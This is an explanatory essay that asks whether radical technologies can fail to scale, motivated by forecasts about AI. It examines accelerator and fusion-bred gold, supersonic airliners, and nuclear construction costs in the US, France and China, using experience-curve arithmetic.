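# Whether advanced technologies are too difficult to scale: historical cases and what they suggest about AI

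## What it means for a technology to fail to scale

Scaling up a technology means going from a working prototype to production and use in large numbers, at a price many people can pay. Many inventions are shown to work, and perhaps sell a few units, but stay rare and expensive. Others look just as unpromising for decades and then become widespread. Anyone who forecasts the effects of a new technology has to guess which will happen, and the question is now pressing for AI. A forecast that AI will transform the economy usually assumes both that somebody will build very capable systems and that those systems will be cheap enough to run nearly everywhere.

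Does the cheapness follow from the building? Linch (2021), in *What are examples of technologies which would be a big deal*, put that question to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Linch wanted historical counterexamples, and a counterexample had to meet four conditions:

- The people working on the technology believed that if they could do it once, it would eventually become very cheap and scalable.
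- Somebody did eventually develop it.
- It turned out not to matter much, because it was not very scalable.
- In hindsight, it would still have mattered a great deal had it been cheap and scalable.

These strict criteria exclude inventions that nobody had hopes for, inventions that nobody has managed to make, and gadgets that would have changed little at any price. The remaining cases test the assumption that whatever people can do once, they can eventually do cheaply and in quantity. Linch thought many of the forum's readers held this assumption without saying so and applied it to human-level AI, anti-ageing treatments and cultured meat.

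Linch wanted a rough prior probability that a radical-seeming technology, once invented, goes on to change civilisation, and reasoned that if a long search turned up only one good counterexample, it would look very safe to assume that such technologies do. That reasoning is incomplete because calculating a base rate (how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases) requires counting the technologies that scaled as well as those that did not, and deciding which past cases are comparable enough to include. Forecasters call that set the reference class, and Linch warned that it might be hard to define. One respondent, Denkenberger, defined it very broadly, citing the small share of patents that earn money as evidence that most technologies never scale.

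### Gold from other metals

Linch could think of one counterexample, alchemy. People in several civilisations spent millennia trying to turn base metals into gold. Physicists learned how in the twentieth century, but the method remained an academic curiosity because, according to Linch, it took too much energy. That explanation is worth checking, because an energy requirement set by physics may be permanent, whereas engineers can sometimes make an expensive machine cheaper.

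An atom is gold if it has 79 protons in its nucleus. Mercury has 80, lead 82 and bismuth 83, and no chemical reaction changes the number. The alchemists did not know this. As the historian Lawrence Principe explains in Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, they thought lead and gold were compounds, and that a skilled enough chemist should be able to turn one into the other.

*The Energy Dependence of 209Bi Fragmentation in Relativistic Nuclear Collisions* (Aleklett, Morrissey and colleagues, 1980) describes how a group at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California made gold from bismuth. The group used a particle accelerator, the Bevalac, to fire carbon and neon nuclei at thin bismuth foils. Some of the collisions removed four protons and a number of neutrons from a bismuth nucleus, leaving a gold nucleus. The group dissolved the foils in acid, extracted the gold and identified its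 isotopes (versions of the element with different numbers of neutrons) by the gamma rays they gave off. The physicists wanted to know how much energy a heavy nucleus absorbs in such a collision, and they chose bismuth over lead because it has a single stable isotope, which made the gold easier to separate. They never confirmed that they had made any gold-197, the stable isotope found in nature, because it does not decay and the amount was too small to detect in other ways.

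The experiment used about a day of beam time, which cost about $5,000 an hour according to Scientific American. Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate and the study's senior author, told the Associated Press that gold made this way would cost "more than one quadrillion dollars per ounce", when the market price was about $560 an ounce.

In one run, Aleklett and colleagues put 6.19 × 10¹³ carbon nuclei through the foils over 13.7 hours, each carrying 4.8 billion electronvolts. The beam's total energy was about 48 kilojoules, or 13 watt-hours, roughly what a phone battery holds. At ordinary electricity prices that energy was worth a fraction of a cent, compared with nearly $70,000 for the machine time. The true electricity bill was larger, because the accelerator drew far more power than ended up in the beam. The main problem was the low yield. The published reaction rates imply about 900 million gold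 atoms in a foil of 133 milligrams per square centimetre, or about a third of a picogram, nearly all of it radioactive. Only about one carbon nucleus in 67,000 made a gold atom in that foil. At that rate, the machine time alone would cost quintillions of dollars per ounce of gold, so Seaborg's figure was, if anything, too low.

Linch's explanation is right about this method, though. At the same yield, producing an ounce of gold would take more than a trillion kilowatt-hours in the beam, which would make the method impractical even if the accelerator were free. But it would take that much energy because the yield is tiny, not because turning one metal into another inherently requires it.

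CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has since made gold as a by-product of other experiments. Its Large Hadron Collider sends beams of lead nuclei at each other at nearly the speed of light. When two nuclei narrowly miss, the electric field of one hits the other as a brief pulse of photons, which can knock out a few protons and neutrons. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. The ALICE Collaboration measured how often this happens by counting the ejected particles in detectors 112.5 metres either side of the collision point (*Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV*, 2024). It found that ejections of three protons are almost as common as the direct nuclear collisions that physicists run the lead beams to study. The detectors do not register the gold itself, so the collaboration infers it from the missing protons using a model, and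 the measurement is uncertain by about a third.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) turns lead into gold, but only in minute amounts. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* puts the peak rate at about 89,000 gold nuclei a second, and the total for the four main experiments between 2015 and 2018 at 86 billion nuclei, or 29 picograms. Making a gram would take about a billion years of continuous operation at the peak rate. Nobody could collect the gold, because each nucleus hits the beam pipe or a collimator and breaks up within a fraction of a second.

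In *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi of Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco company, proposed making gold by the tonne. Until then, making gold from other elements had looked like a technology that would never scale. Their method uses the neutrons from a power plant that fuses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one fast neutron. Tritium is so scarce that any such plant must breed its own by letting the neutrons hit lithium. Each neutron makes at most one replacement tritium nucleus, and some neutrons are always lost, so the plant also needs a material that multiplies neutrons. When a fast neutron knocks another out of a nucleus in this material, two come out. Designers usually choose beryllium, lead or lithium, but Rutkowski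 and his colleagues propose mercury-198. When a mercury-198 nucleus loses a neutron, it becomes mercury-197, which decays into stable gold with a half-life of 64 hours. The plant has to multiply neutrons anyway, so the gold is a by-product.

In their computer simulation, a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat makes 2,953 kilograms of gold a year and still breeds more tritium than it burns. At $100,000 a kilogram, the gold is worth about $300 million a year, somewhat more than the plant would earn from electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour. They calculate that for a plant costing $3 billion, the gold raises the value of the investment from roughly break-even to over $3 billion. In a follow-up from the same company, *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, Parisi and Azad (2026) assume a price of $175,000 a kilogram and estimate that gold would triple a plant's revenue.

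The reaction needs neutrons above about 9 million electronvolts, which comes to about 1,200 megawatt-hours for each kilogram of gold. At $50 a megawatt-hour, and with none wasted, that energy would cost about $61,000, less than the gold is worth. In the fusion scheme, the producer wouldn't have to buy the energy, because the same plant sells energy. For accelerators, Rutkowski and colleagues blame the cost of the infrastructure and the low production rates, and the Berkeley numbers support this.

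That does not make the proposal a good bet. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. The reference design also holds 622 tonnes of mercury-198, and since only a tenth of natural mercury is that isotope, filling one reactor means processing more than 6,000 tonnes of the ordinary metal. According to the paper, existing stockpiles and waste could supply 14,000 tonnes over ten years, enough for two such reactors. (More compact kinds of fusion device might need under 6 tonnes of the isotope, according to the paper, in which case the same supply would fill far more of them.) The gold would also come out slightly radioactive. It would need about 14 years in storage before a seller could ship it without a radioactivity label, and at the 8% discount rate that the paper applies to the plant, gold sold 14 years late is worth about a third of gold sold today. The company answers that most owners keep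 gold in vaults anyway and would buy it early at a discount, and that purer mercury would shorten the wait. It may be right. But the proposal still exists only on paper. Ahmed Diallo, a plasma physicist at the US Department of Energy's Princeton laboratory, told the Financial Times that "on paper it looks great", but the paper had not yet gone through peer review when ZME Science's *This startup claims it can turn mercury into gold using fusion energy* appeared.

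Alchemy also fits Linch's conditions poorly. Alchemists expected to make cheap gold chemically, but gold was eventually made by an entirely different process, by people who did not expect it to be cheap. The fourth condition is also doubtful, because much of gold's price comes from its scarcity. An alchemist who succeeded in making large amounts would have made gold much cheaper, though still useful and attractive. Rutkowski and colleagues calculate that fusion plants producing 1.65 terawatts of heat would match the 3,300 tonnes of gold that the world's mines produced in 2024, and they accept that the price might fall as supply grew.

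### What counts as failure

The replies to Linch are more useful for their distinctions than for their examples, and Charlie Steiner's is probably the best. In his sense, a technology fails to scale when making more of it does not lower the cost of each unit, whether or not that cost is high. Private tutoring fails to scale because every pupil needs an hour of somebody's time, whereas solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them. Some activities get harder as they grow, and Steiner suggested direct democracy and the maintenance of a large computer program as examples. Others depend on a limited resource, such as europium, the element that gave colour television tubes their red. Berkeley's gold was expensive and also did not get cheaper with volume, since a second day of beam time would have produced twice the gold for twice the money. Technologies often have one of these properties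 without the other, however, and for a forecaster a high price that falls with volume is a much smaller worry than a moderate price that does not.

A user called kokotajlod suggested trips to the Moon, fusion and nuclear power as examples, then partly withdrew them, reasoning that all three could scale but had met political and cultural obstacles. Another user, JP Addison, replied that this seemed true only of nuclear power. Linch excluded such cases in a remark added after posting the question, which tests the assumption that a technology can scale. A society that blocks a technology does not refute that assumption. The line between technical and political obstacles is clear in principle but blurs in practice, because safety rules and long licensing processes raise building costs, and these increases are hard to separate from the costs of technical difficulty. Pivocajs described a related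 problem, in which people solve what they think is a technical problem and only then discover that it was social. His example was a national database of medical records, which engineers know how to build but which, as far as he knew, no country had.

It is often impossible to tell at the time whether a technology cannot scale or just cannot scale yet. Harrison D brought up an old idea for a weapon, heavy tungsten rods dropped from orbit, which is impractical because lifting tungsten into space is so expensive. Cheap enough launches would change that. The essay *Timing Technology* describes two visions that were right but decades early. Researchers at MIT's Media Lab, the subject of a late-1980s book, foresaw much of the ordinary digital life of the 1990s and 2000s, and in 1989 the company General Magic had a nearly identical vision of small networked touchscreen devices. Someone judging these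 visions in 1995 would have called them failures. Linch suggested that human-level AI might similarly prove scientifically possible but uneconomic in its first form, and become affordable decades later by an entirely different route.

Kokotajlod also raised the ambiguity between what people could scale and what they did scale. Making gold is cheaper now than it was the first time, he pointed out, and physicists could do it on a much larger scale, but nobody bothers because they have better things to do. Counting every technology that nobody scaled would make failures very common, while counting only those that nobody could scale might exclude alchemy. Including price in the definition resolves this, so that a technology fails to scale if its cost cannot reach a level that many buyers would pay. Gold made this way cost a quadrillion dollars an ounce in 1980, so it could become much cheaper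 and still fail to scale.

### Scaling up, diffusion and the experience curve

This is why the definition at the start includes a condition about price. It doesn't require that people adopt the technology, though adoption is often treated as part of scaling. Diffusion is the spread of an available technology among the people and firms that could use it, and it can fail even when production scales. One of the replies to Linch mentioned keyboard layouts such as Dvorak, which may be more efficient than QWERTY. Hardly anyone uses Dvorak, even though the keyboards cost no more to make and production could easily scale up. Accelerator gold has the opposite problem, because many people would buy it but there is none to sell.

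AI researchers mostly use "scaling" to mean making models more capable by using more computing power and data. This is better called training scale-up, to distinguish it from scaling up. The two can conflict, because a larger model may do more but also cost more each time somebody uses it. Evidence that training scale-up works does not show that the resulting systems will be cheap to run in large quantities, and neither successful training nor low running costs would show how fast firms will adopt them.

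For cost there is a standard piece of arithmetic, the experience curve, which relates the cost of a unit to the total number of units that producers have made so far:

C(x) = C(1)·x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b determines how steeply cost falls. Each time x doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling. If b is about 0.32, each doubling multiplies cost by 0.8, so the learning rate is 20%. After ten doublings, producers have made 1,024 times as many units and cost is about 11% of its starting value (0.8¹⁰). With a learning rate of 5%, it would be about 60%. The learning rate can also be negative. If each doubling raises cost by 10%, ten doublings multiply it by about 2.6.

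In the formula, cost falls because producers make more units, not because time passes. Each doubling takes as many units as all earlier production, so the decline slows as production grows from a hundred units to a hundred million, unless demand keeps growing. Somebody also has to buy the early, expensive units, because a technology that finds no customers at its first price never moves down its curve, however steep the curve might have been.

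The curve summarizes past costs, and nothing guarantees that it will continue. It may eventually reach a cost floor, a minimum set by physics, biology or a scarce input that more production cannot remove. Suppose that 30% of a product's initial cost is a rare metal at a fixed price, and that the other 70% falls by 20% with each doubling. After ten doublings the product costs 38% of what it did at first, compared with 11% if the whole cost had fallen at that rate, and it can never cost less than 30%. The measured learning rate falls from 14% at the first doubling to 4% at the eleventh. Someone who fitted a curve to the first few points and extended it would greatly underestimate later costs.

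A high starting cost can keep a technology from scaling just as a cost floor can. Seaborg put the cost of accelerator gold at a quadrillion dollars an ounce. If that figure is right, and the cost fell by a generous 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, reaching $560 an ounce would take about 126 doublings. Starting from a third of a picogram, producers would by then have made about half the Moon's mass in gold. They would have needed a different process long before that, which is what the fusion proposal offers.

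## Why supersonic airliners stayed rare

Unlike gold made in accelerators, supersonic airliners reached customers. For 27 years, anyone who could afford the fare could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Governments paid to develop the aircraft, and its makers expected to sell hundreds, but airlines put only 14 into service.

### What the forecasters expected

In the 1950s, it seemed easy to predict that supersonic airliners would become common. Airliners had become faster every decade, and by 1956 the United States had a bomber, the B-58, that could fly at Mach 2 (twice the local speed of sound). A British government committee reported in 1959 that a supersonic airliner was feasible and that the market might support between 150 and 500 of them. It expected costs to start above those of ordinary jets and advancing technology to eliminate the difference. Linch was asking about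 this belief, which was held by people who knew the subject well.

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, under a treaty with no exit clause. Early estimates put the development cost at £150–170 million, and by 1973 it had grown about fivefold. At one point airlines held options on more than 100 aircraft, and at the end of the 1960s the British manufacturer projected sales of 200 to 250. Nearly every airline then cancelled its options. The two countries built 20 Concordes, six of them for development. The other 14 went to British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, for far less than the planes had cost to produce. Production ended in 1979, and the last paying passengers flew in October 2003.

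The Soviet Tu-144 flew before Concorde, in December 1968, but was less successful. Unlike Concorde, it could not cruise without afterburners, which inject fuel into the exhaust for extra thrust. The early version could fly only about 1,600 miles, compared with more than 4,000 for Concorde. The Tupolev design bureau built 16, and the state airline Aeroflot carried passengers in them for only seven months, until June 1978.

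In June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes, President Kennedy announced an American rival. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back for supersonic flight, but the planned aircraft became too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and Boeing replaced the design in 1968. In 1971, according to Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed*, 216 representatives and 51 senators voted against further support. The government had spent over $800 million and had only a wooden mock-up of the aircraft.

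### Why speed costs so much fuel

An aircraft flying below the speed of sound sends pressure waves ahead of it, so the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* explains that this does not happen above the speed of sound. The aircraft instead compresses the air abruptly into shock waves. Creating them adds resistance that engineers call wave drag, and the engines must supply extra energy to overcome it for as long as the flight stays supersonic.

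A slender aircraft with narrow swept wings makes weaker shock waves, but such wings give poor lift at the low speeds of takeoff and landing. Engines involve a similar compromise. The large turbofans that are most efficient on ordinary jets work badly at Mach 2. A turbojet does better at that speed, but near the airport it is loud and burns a lot of fuel.

How much all this costs can be seen from the standard equation for the distance an aircraft can cruise:

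R = (V/f) · (L/D) · ln(W₀/W₁)

Here V is speed, f is the fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio was about 7 at Mach 2, while that of the Boeing 747, a large subsonic jet that entered service in 1970, was about 17 at Mach 0.85. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, which nearly made up for its lower ratio. Multiplying Mach number by lift-to-drag ratio gives 14 for Concorde and about 14.5 for the 747.

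Concorde needed more fuel mainly because it carried so little payload for its weight. Passengers and cargo made up about 6% of its total weight, compared with about 20% of a 747's, so each passenger travelled with more than three times as much aircraft and fuel. Supersonic flight takes roughly five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight to move the same load. After adjusting for the difference in payload, Concorde still burned about 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per mile for each tonne of aircraft. The effects of speed and drag nearly cancel, so the engines must account for most of this remaining difference.

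Supersonic airliners also had little margin for error. Fuel makes up about half their takeoff weight, so one that needs 1% more fuel can carry about 8% less payload. If Concorde's range had been 2% shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

Airlines judge an aircraft by its cost per seat. A Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 and carried about a quarter of the passengers, so each seat cost about eight times as much to buy. It also cost about twice as much to operate, which again makes each seat about eight times as expensive. If that operating figure is per hour of flight, the shorter crossing reduces the difference to about four times per trip. An aircraft that crosses in half the time can also make twice as many crossings, which would have spread the purchase price over more trips. But British Airways flew each Concorde an average of 2.6 hours a day, compared with the 7.5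 it had expected.

### The boom over land

The shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone that sweeps across the ground, so the sonic boom is heard along the whole supersonic part of the route, not just where the aircraft passes the speed of sound. William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned against supersonic airliners, estimated that the boom covered a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. Concorde's boom came without warning. It raised the air pressure by only about 0.1%, but according to Popular Science that is about 15 times the thump of the bass at a concert.

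Nobody knew how people would take to living under this, so in 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, tried it on Oklahoma City. For six months residents heard eight booms a day, starting at seven in the morning. The agency logged more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 damage claims. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the trial. Supporters of the airliner had hoped that people would get used to the noise, and these figures point the other way. (The FAA presented the 73% as good news.)

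In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. According to its 2026 proposal to repeal the ban, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, the agency prohibited supersonic speed rather than setting a limit on sonic booms because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms.

Without the overland routes, the makers lost most of the sales that might have spread the development cost over more aircraft. If that cost was about £800 million, it came to £3.2 million for each aircraft in a fleet of 250, but £57 million for each of the 14 that entered service. The makers also got less practice, because they built only 20 aircraft, which is a little over four doublings of production, while 250 would have been about eight. If each doubling cut the cost of building an aircraft by 20%, the 250th would have cost less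 than half as much to build as the twentieth.

Airlines had a different reason from the makers for staying away, which was that Concorde lost money in service. British Airways and Air France never had to repay the development cost, and they got their Concordes at a steep discount. Even leaving out the cost of the aircraft, both airlines lost money on them in nearly every one of the first five years.

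### Which cause was enough

Supersonic airliners struggled even when oil was cheap, so the oil price does not explain why they stayed rare. The 1973 oil crisis certainly hurt sales of Concorde, which needed five to seven times the fuel. But while oil was still at its low 1960s prices, Boeing had already told the government that it no longer planned to put its own supersonic airliner into production. To meet a stricter noise limit, the aircraft needed new engines and a new wing, and Boeing expected it to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much. In the 1990s, when oil was cheap again, NASA and the main American manufacturers worked on the technology for a 300-seat aircraft that would fly supersonically only over water. They gave up in 1999 because airport noise limits kept tightening and the cost per seat remained too high.

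Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* blames the ban on overland supersonic flight for "busting the business case" and for turning manufacturers towards small gains in efficiency. Boom wants to sell supersonic airliners, so it has an interest in this account, though the account might still be right. The ocean routes are the best evidence against it. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, yet London to New York was the only route that made money. British Airways eventually reported profits by cutting nearly all its other Concorde routes and raising fares, but those profits excluded the cost of the aircraft.

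Overland routes would have supported a fleet larger than 14 aircraft, which would have spread the high cost of spare parts and maintenance. Defenders of the regulatory explanation could therefore argue that the ocean routes were not a fair test. A larger fleet would have narrowed the cost gap, but it would not have changed the fuel burn or the weight available for passengers. The Soviet airline Aeroflot also flew the Tu-144 over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, and still withdrew it. This is only weak evidence against the regulatory explanation, because the Tu-144 was a poor aircraft, with a cabin so loud that passengers passed each other notes.

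Physics makes supersonic flight expensive, but whether travellers will pay for it also depends on what they get. Jets replaced propeller aircraft even though they cost airlines several times as much to buy. Concorde saved travellers about three and a half hours between London and New York. If a ticket cost $3,500 more than an ordinary one, it would be worth buying only for someone who valued an hour at $1,000 or more and could not have spent the longer flight working or asleep. Few people are in that position, and they are spread unevenly across the world's air routes, which is probably why one route was profitable and the others were not.

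The fuel and weight penalty and the modest value of the hours saved would together probably have kept supersonic airliners rare. Without the ban on supersonic flight over land, there might have been a few hundred of them, carrying the rich across continents as well as oceans, but they seem unlikely to have displaced ordinary jets. Even with the ban, ocean routes would have been a viable business if costs had been closer to a 747's.

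The British committee was right that technology would advance, but it missed that competing aircraft would improve too. The 747 drove down the cost of crossing the Atlantic just as Concorde was nearing service, and the payload share of ordinary jets has since risen to about 24%. Concorde's problem was therefore less an absolute cost floor than that physics kept it more expensive than a slower aircraft that was good enough.

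### The revival as a test

If the overland ban is what kept supersonic airliners rare, they should return once it is lifted, and the United States has begun something like a test of this. Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, first flew faster than sound in January 2025 and did so again in February, with no boom audible on the ground. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed that deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. It must also write a separate standard for takeoff and landing noise, and it aims to finish both by mid-2027, according to Free Times's *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). A bill to lift the ban passed the House in March 2026 and then went to the Senate.

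The proposal would legalise supersonic flight only if the operator shows that any sonic boom raises the pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times the limit.

Boom's answer is a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, which bends the shock waves upward. If the aircraft is not flying too fast, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. Blick's *Concorde-Erbe* (2026) gives Mach 1.3 as the top speed at which Overture, Boom's planned airliner, could do this, compared with its normal cruise of Mach 1.7. But the technique works only while the aircraft's speed over the ground stays below the speed of sound in the air near the ground, about 760 miles an hour. Flying at Mach 1.3 without a boom therefore requires a strong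 headwind, which cancels the extra speed. In still air, the cruise from New York to Los Angeles would take about 3.3 hours instead of the 4.4 that an ordinary jet needs. Saving 70 minutes is a much weaker selling point than Concorde's three and a half hours.

Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at roughly today's business-class fares. According to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American Airlines and Japan Airlines. All three had signed up by 2022, well before the order to lift the ban. The agreements are also conditional. UA.News' *United CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* describes them as undisclosed deposits plus an option to buy once the aircraft is commercially ready. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large engine makers declined to join, so Boom is developing its own engine.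 It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. The core will go first into gas turbines for data centres. Boom hopes these will help pay for the airliner, but a $1.25 billion order for 29 of them collapsed in September.

Boom's official date for carrying passengers on Overture, its supersonic airliner, was 2029. In March 2026 United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, put the chance of Overture ever entering service at 50-50. In October he said Boom would miss the 2029 date, and days later Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, conceded that it might be "a year or two later than we hoped". Boom finished its airliner factory in North Carolina in 2024, and the factory has been mostly idle since.

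This does not refute the regulatory explanation, because the ban is still in force and a new airliner takes many years to develop under any rules. But airlines and engine makers could see from the June 2025 order which way the law was going, and so far there has been no surge of buyers. Firmer evidence will come after the rules are final, when the three airlines have to decide whether to turn their options into purchases.

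## Why nuclear construction costs rose in some countries and fell in China

Nuclear power plants do not share Concorde's fuel problem. Uranium accounts for less than a tenth of the cost of nuclear electricity, and building the plant accounts for about two-thirds, according to the MIT nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno in MIT Climate Portal's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026). Nuclear power spread much further than supersonic flight and still supplies about 17% of American electricity. But American plants became more expensive as the industry built more of them, so nuclear power failed to scale in Charlie Steiner's sense. Kokotajlod, in his reply to Linch, blamed political obstacles, and several countries have now built enough reactors to test that explanation.

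### The forecasts and the two building programmes

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Engineers were more cautious, but they also expected costs to fall, and many still do. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that published forecasts assume learning rates of 1% to 10%.

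French planners also expected enormous demand. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, reports that the state utility EDF once expected France to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000. EDF planned to generate this with 80 ordinary reactors and 20 fast breeders, which make more fuel than they use. Actual demand in 2000 was about 430 terawatt-hours.

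The two countries organised their programmes in nearly opposite ways. Many American utilities bought reactors from four competing manufacturers, and almost every plant had its own size and layout. Plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241% more than planned. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities started no new plants for decades.

France had a single buyer, EDF, which ordered reactors in large batches and at first used proven designs under licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. EDF's former head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that the company saved engineers' clever improvements for the next series, on the principle that "right now, we change nothing". France built 58 of these reactors, which eventually supplied nearly 80% of its electricity. Each took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 for a sample of American reactors.

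### Where the American money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues collected the construction costs of 107 American plants. They used the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in one night and pay no interest. (That leaves out a lot. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s.)

They estimate a learning rate of −115%, meaning that each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost of a kilowatt by 2.15. At that rate, three doublings would multiply the cost by about ten. The rate can't describe the industry's whole history, because going from one plant to 107 takes about 6.7 doublings, which would multiply the cost by more than 150, far more than the actual rise. The estimate probably reflects the 1970s and 1980s, when costs rose steeply while total capacity, already large, doubled only a few times.

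The average cost of all reactors could rise even if some designs got cheaper. Industry guidelines predict that costs fall by 6% with each doubling of a design's total capacity beyond 8 gigawatts, and four American designs passed that threshold. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth. This is evidence against the idea that using a standard reactor is enough to bring costs down, but the evidence is limited because plants with the same reactor differed in many other ways.

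The researchers had accounts covering 1976 to 1987 that divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items. The reactor stayed the same, but the plant became far more expensive. Indirect costs, which include head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72% of the increase. The people who compiled the government database behind these figures blamed new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, managers' preoccupation with inspectors, and the low morale that followed.

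The researchers then modelled the containment, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, because its simple shape let them calculate the materials needed from published drawings. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The design did not change until 1987, but over that period the steel installed per hour of labour fell by 40% and the concrete by 50%. Productivity fell throughout American construction, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites. According to interviews, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials and tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules conflicted.

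After 1987, costs rose mainly because of a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which uses natural air flow for emergency cooling so that operators have less to do in an accident. Air has to pass between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so the two can no longer support each other, and the steel had to be five times as thick. To keep the cost from rising, crews would have had to install steel about ten times as fast as before. At the two American AP1000 sites, they installed it three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

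Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost to safety staff and procedures that directly interrupted construction, and roughly another 30% to research and redesign. They attribute the rest to "worsening despite doing", meaning problems such as poor supply management and falling morale. This division is rough. Some of the redesign also served safety, and some of the low morale came from constant rule changes, so 30% is better read as the minimum share due to regulation. These figures cover only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

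### Whether France learned or forgot

French costs also rose, so the disorganised American industry cannot be the whole explanation. Grubler estimated the French costs before anyone had published figures for individual reactors. He divided each year's total construction spending among the reactors then being built, assuming that spending on each one rose to a peak and then declined. By this method, the last four reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first ones. He called this "negative learning by doing" in his journal article, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010).

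Grubler suspected that costs rose because of the technology itself. Nuclear plants are so large and complex that builders get few chances to repeat the same job, and as engineers gain experience, they find new problems and add systems to solve them. But he also listed causes specific to France. EDF moved to larger reactors, the industry replaced American designs with French ones, and the last series, the N4, was almost entirely new. Because demand had fallen far short of forecasts, the industry also spread its last orders over more years to preserve jobs and skills, which probably raised costs. These were all choices, which weakens his case that rising costs are intrinsic to the technology.

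In 2012 the French Court of Auditors published the actual cost of each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that Grubler's estimates were about right for the early reactors but much too high for the later ones. It compared the first pair, at Fessenheim (€0.84 per watt in 2010 money), with the last, at Civaux (€1.25), and put the increase at about 1.5 times. But the pair at Chooz, which has the same N4 design as Civaux, cost €1.64 per watt, nearly twice as much as Fessenheim. Depending on which later pair is used, French costs therefore rose to between about 1.5 and 2 times their initial level, well short of 3.5 times.

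Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found learning within each type of reactor. Each earlier reactor of the same type lowered the cost by about 0.6%, while experience with reactors in general did not lower it. The evidence is thin. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, total experience and construction time all increased together, so they found no significant effects with an ordinary regression. They got significant results only when they combined the variables into two composite factors. The raw figures are also mixed. At Paluel the second pair cost about a quarter less than the first, and Civaux cost about a quarter less than Chooz, but at Tricastin and Cruas the second pair cost more.

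They disagreed with Grubler, who thought that safety had contributed little to the increase in costs. In their data, reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns and losses of output had cost more to build.

The next French reactor, Flamanville 3, went far worse than anything in either dataset. *French Lessons* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the original plan as €3.2 billion and 54 months. The reactor took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion. It was a new, larger design, and Grubler had already suggested that French builders might have lost critical skills since their previous order in 1992.

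### What happened in China

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiles construction costs from public sources for China, which had 58 operating reactors in 2024. It reports that costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly flat since. Chinese builders usually take five or six years to build a reactor, about half as long as French and American builders.

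The main explanation offered for China's falling costs is that Chinese firms learned to make reactor parts themselves. From the 1990s to 2005, China imported reactors, while Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler components. Over the next five years, these firms began making safety-critical parts such as reactor cores, and the country ramped up to about 30 reactors of two domestic types. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones.

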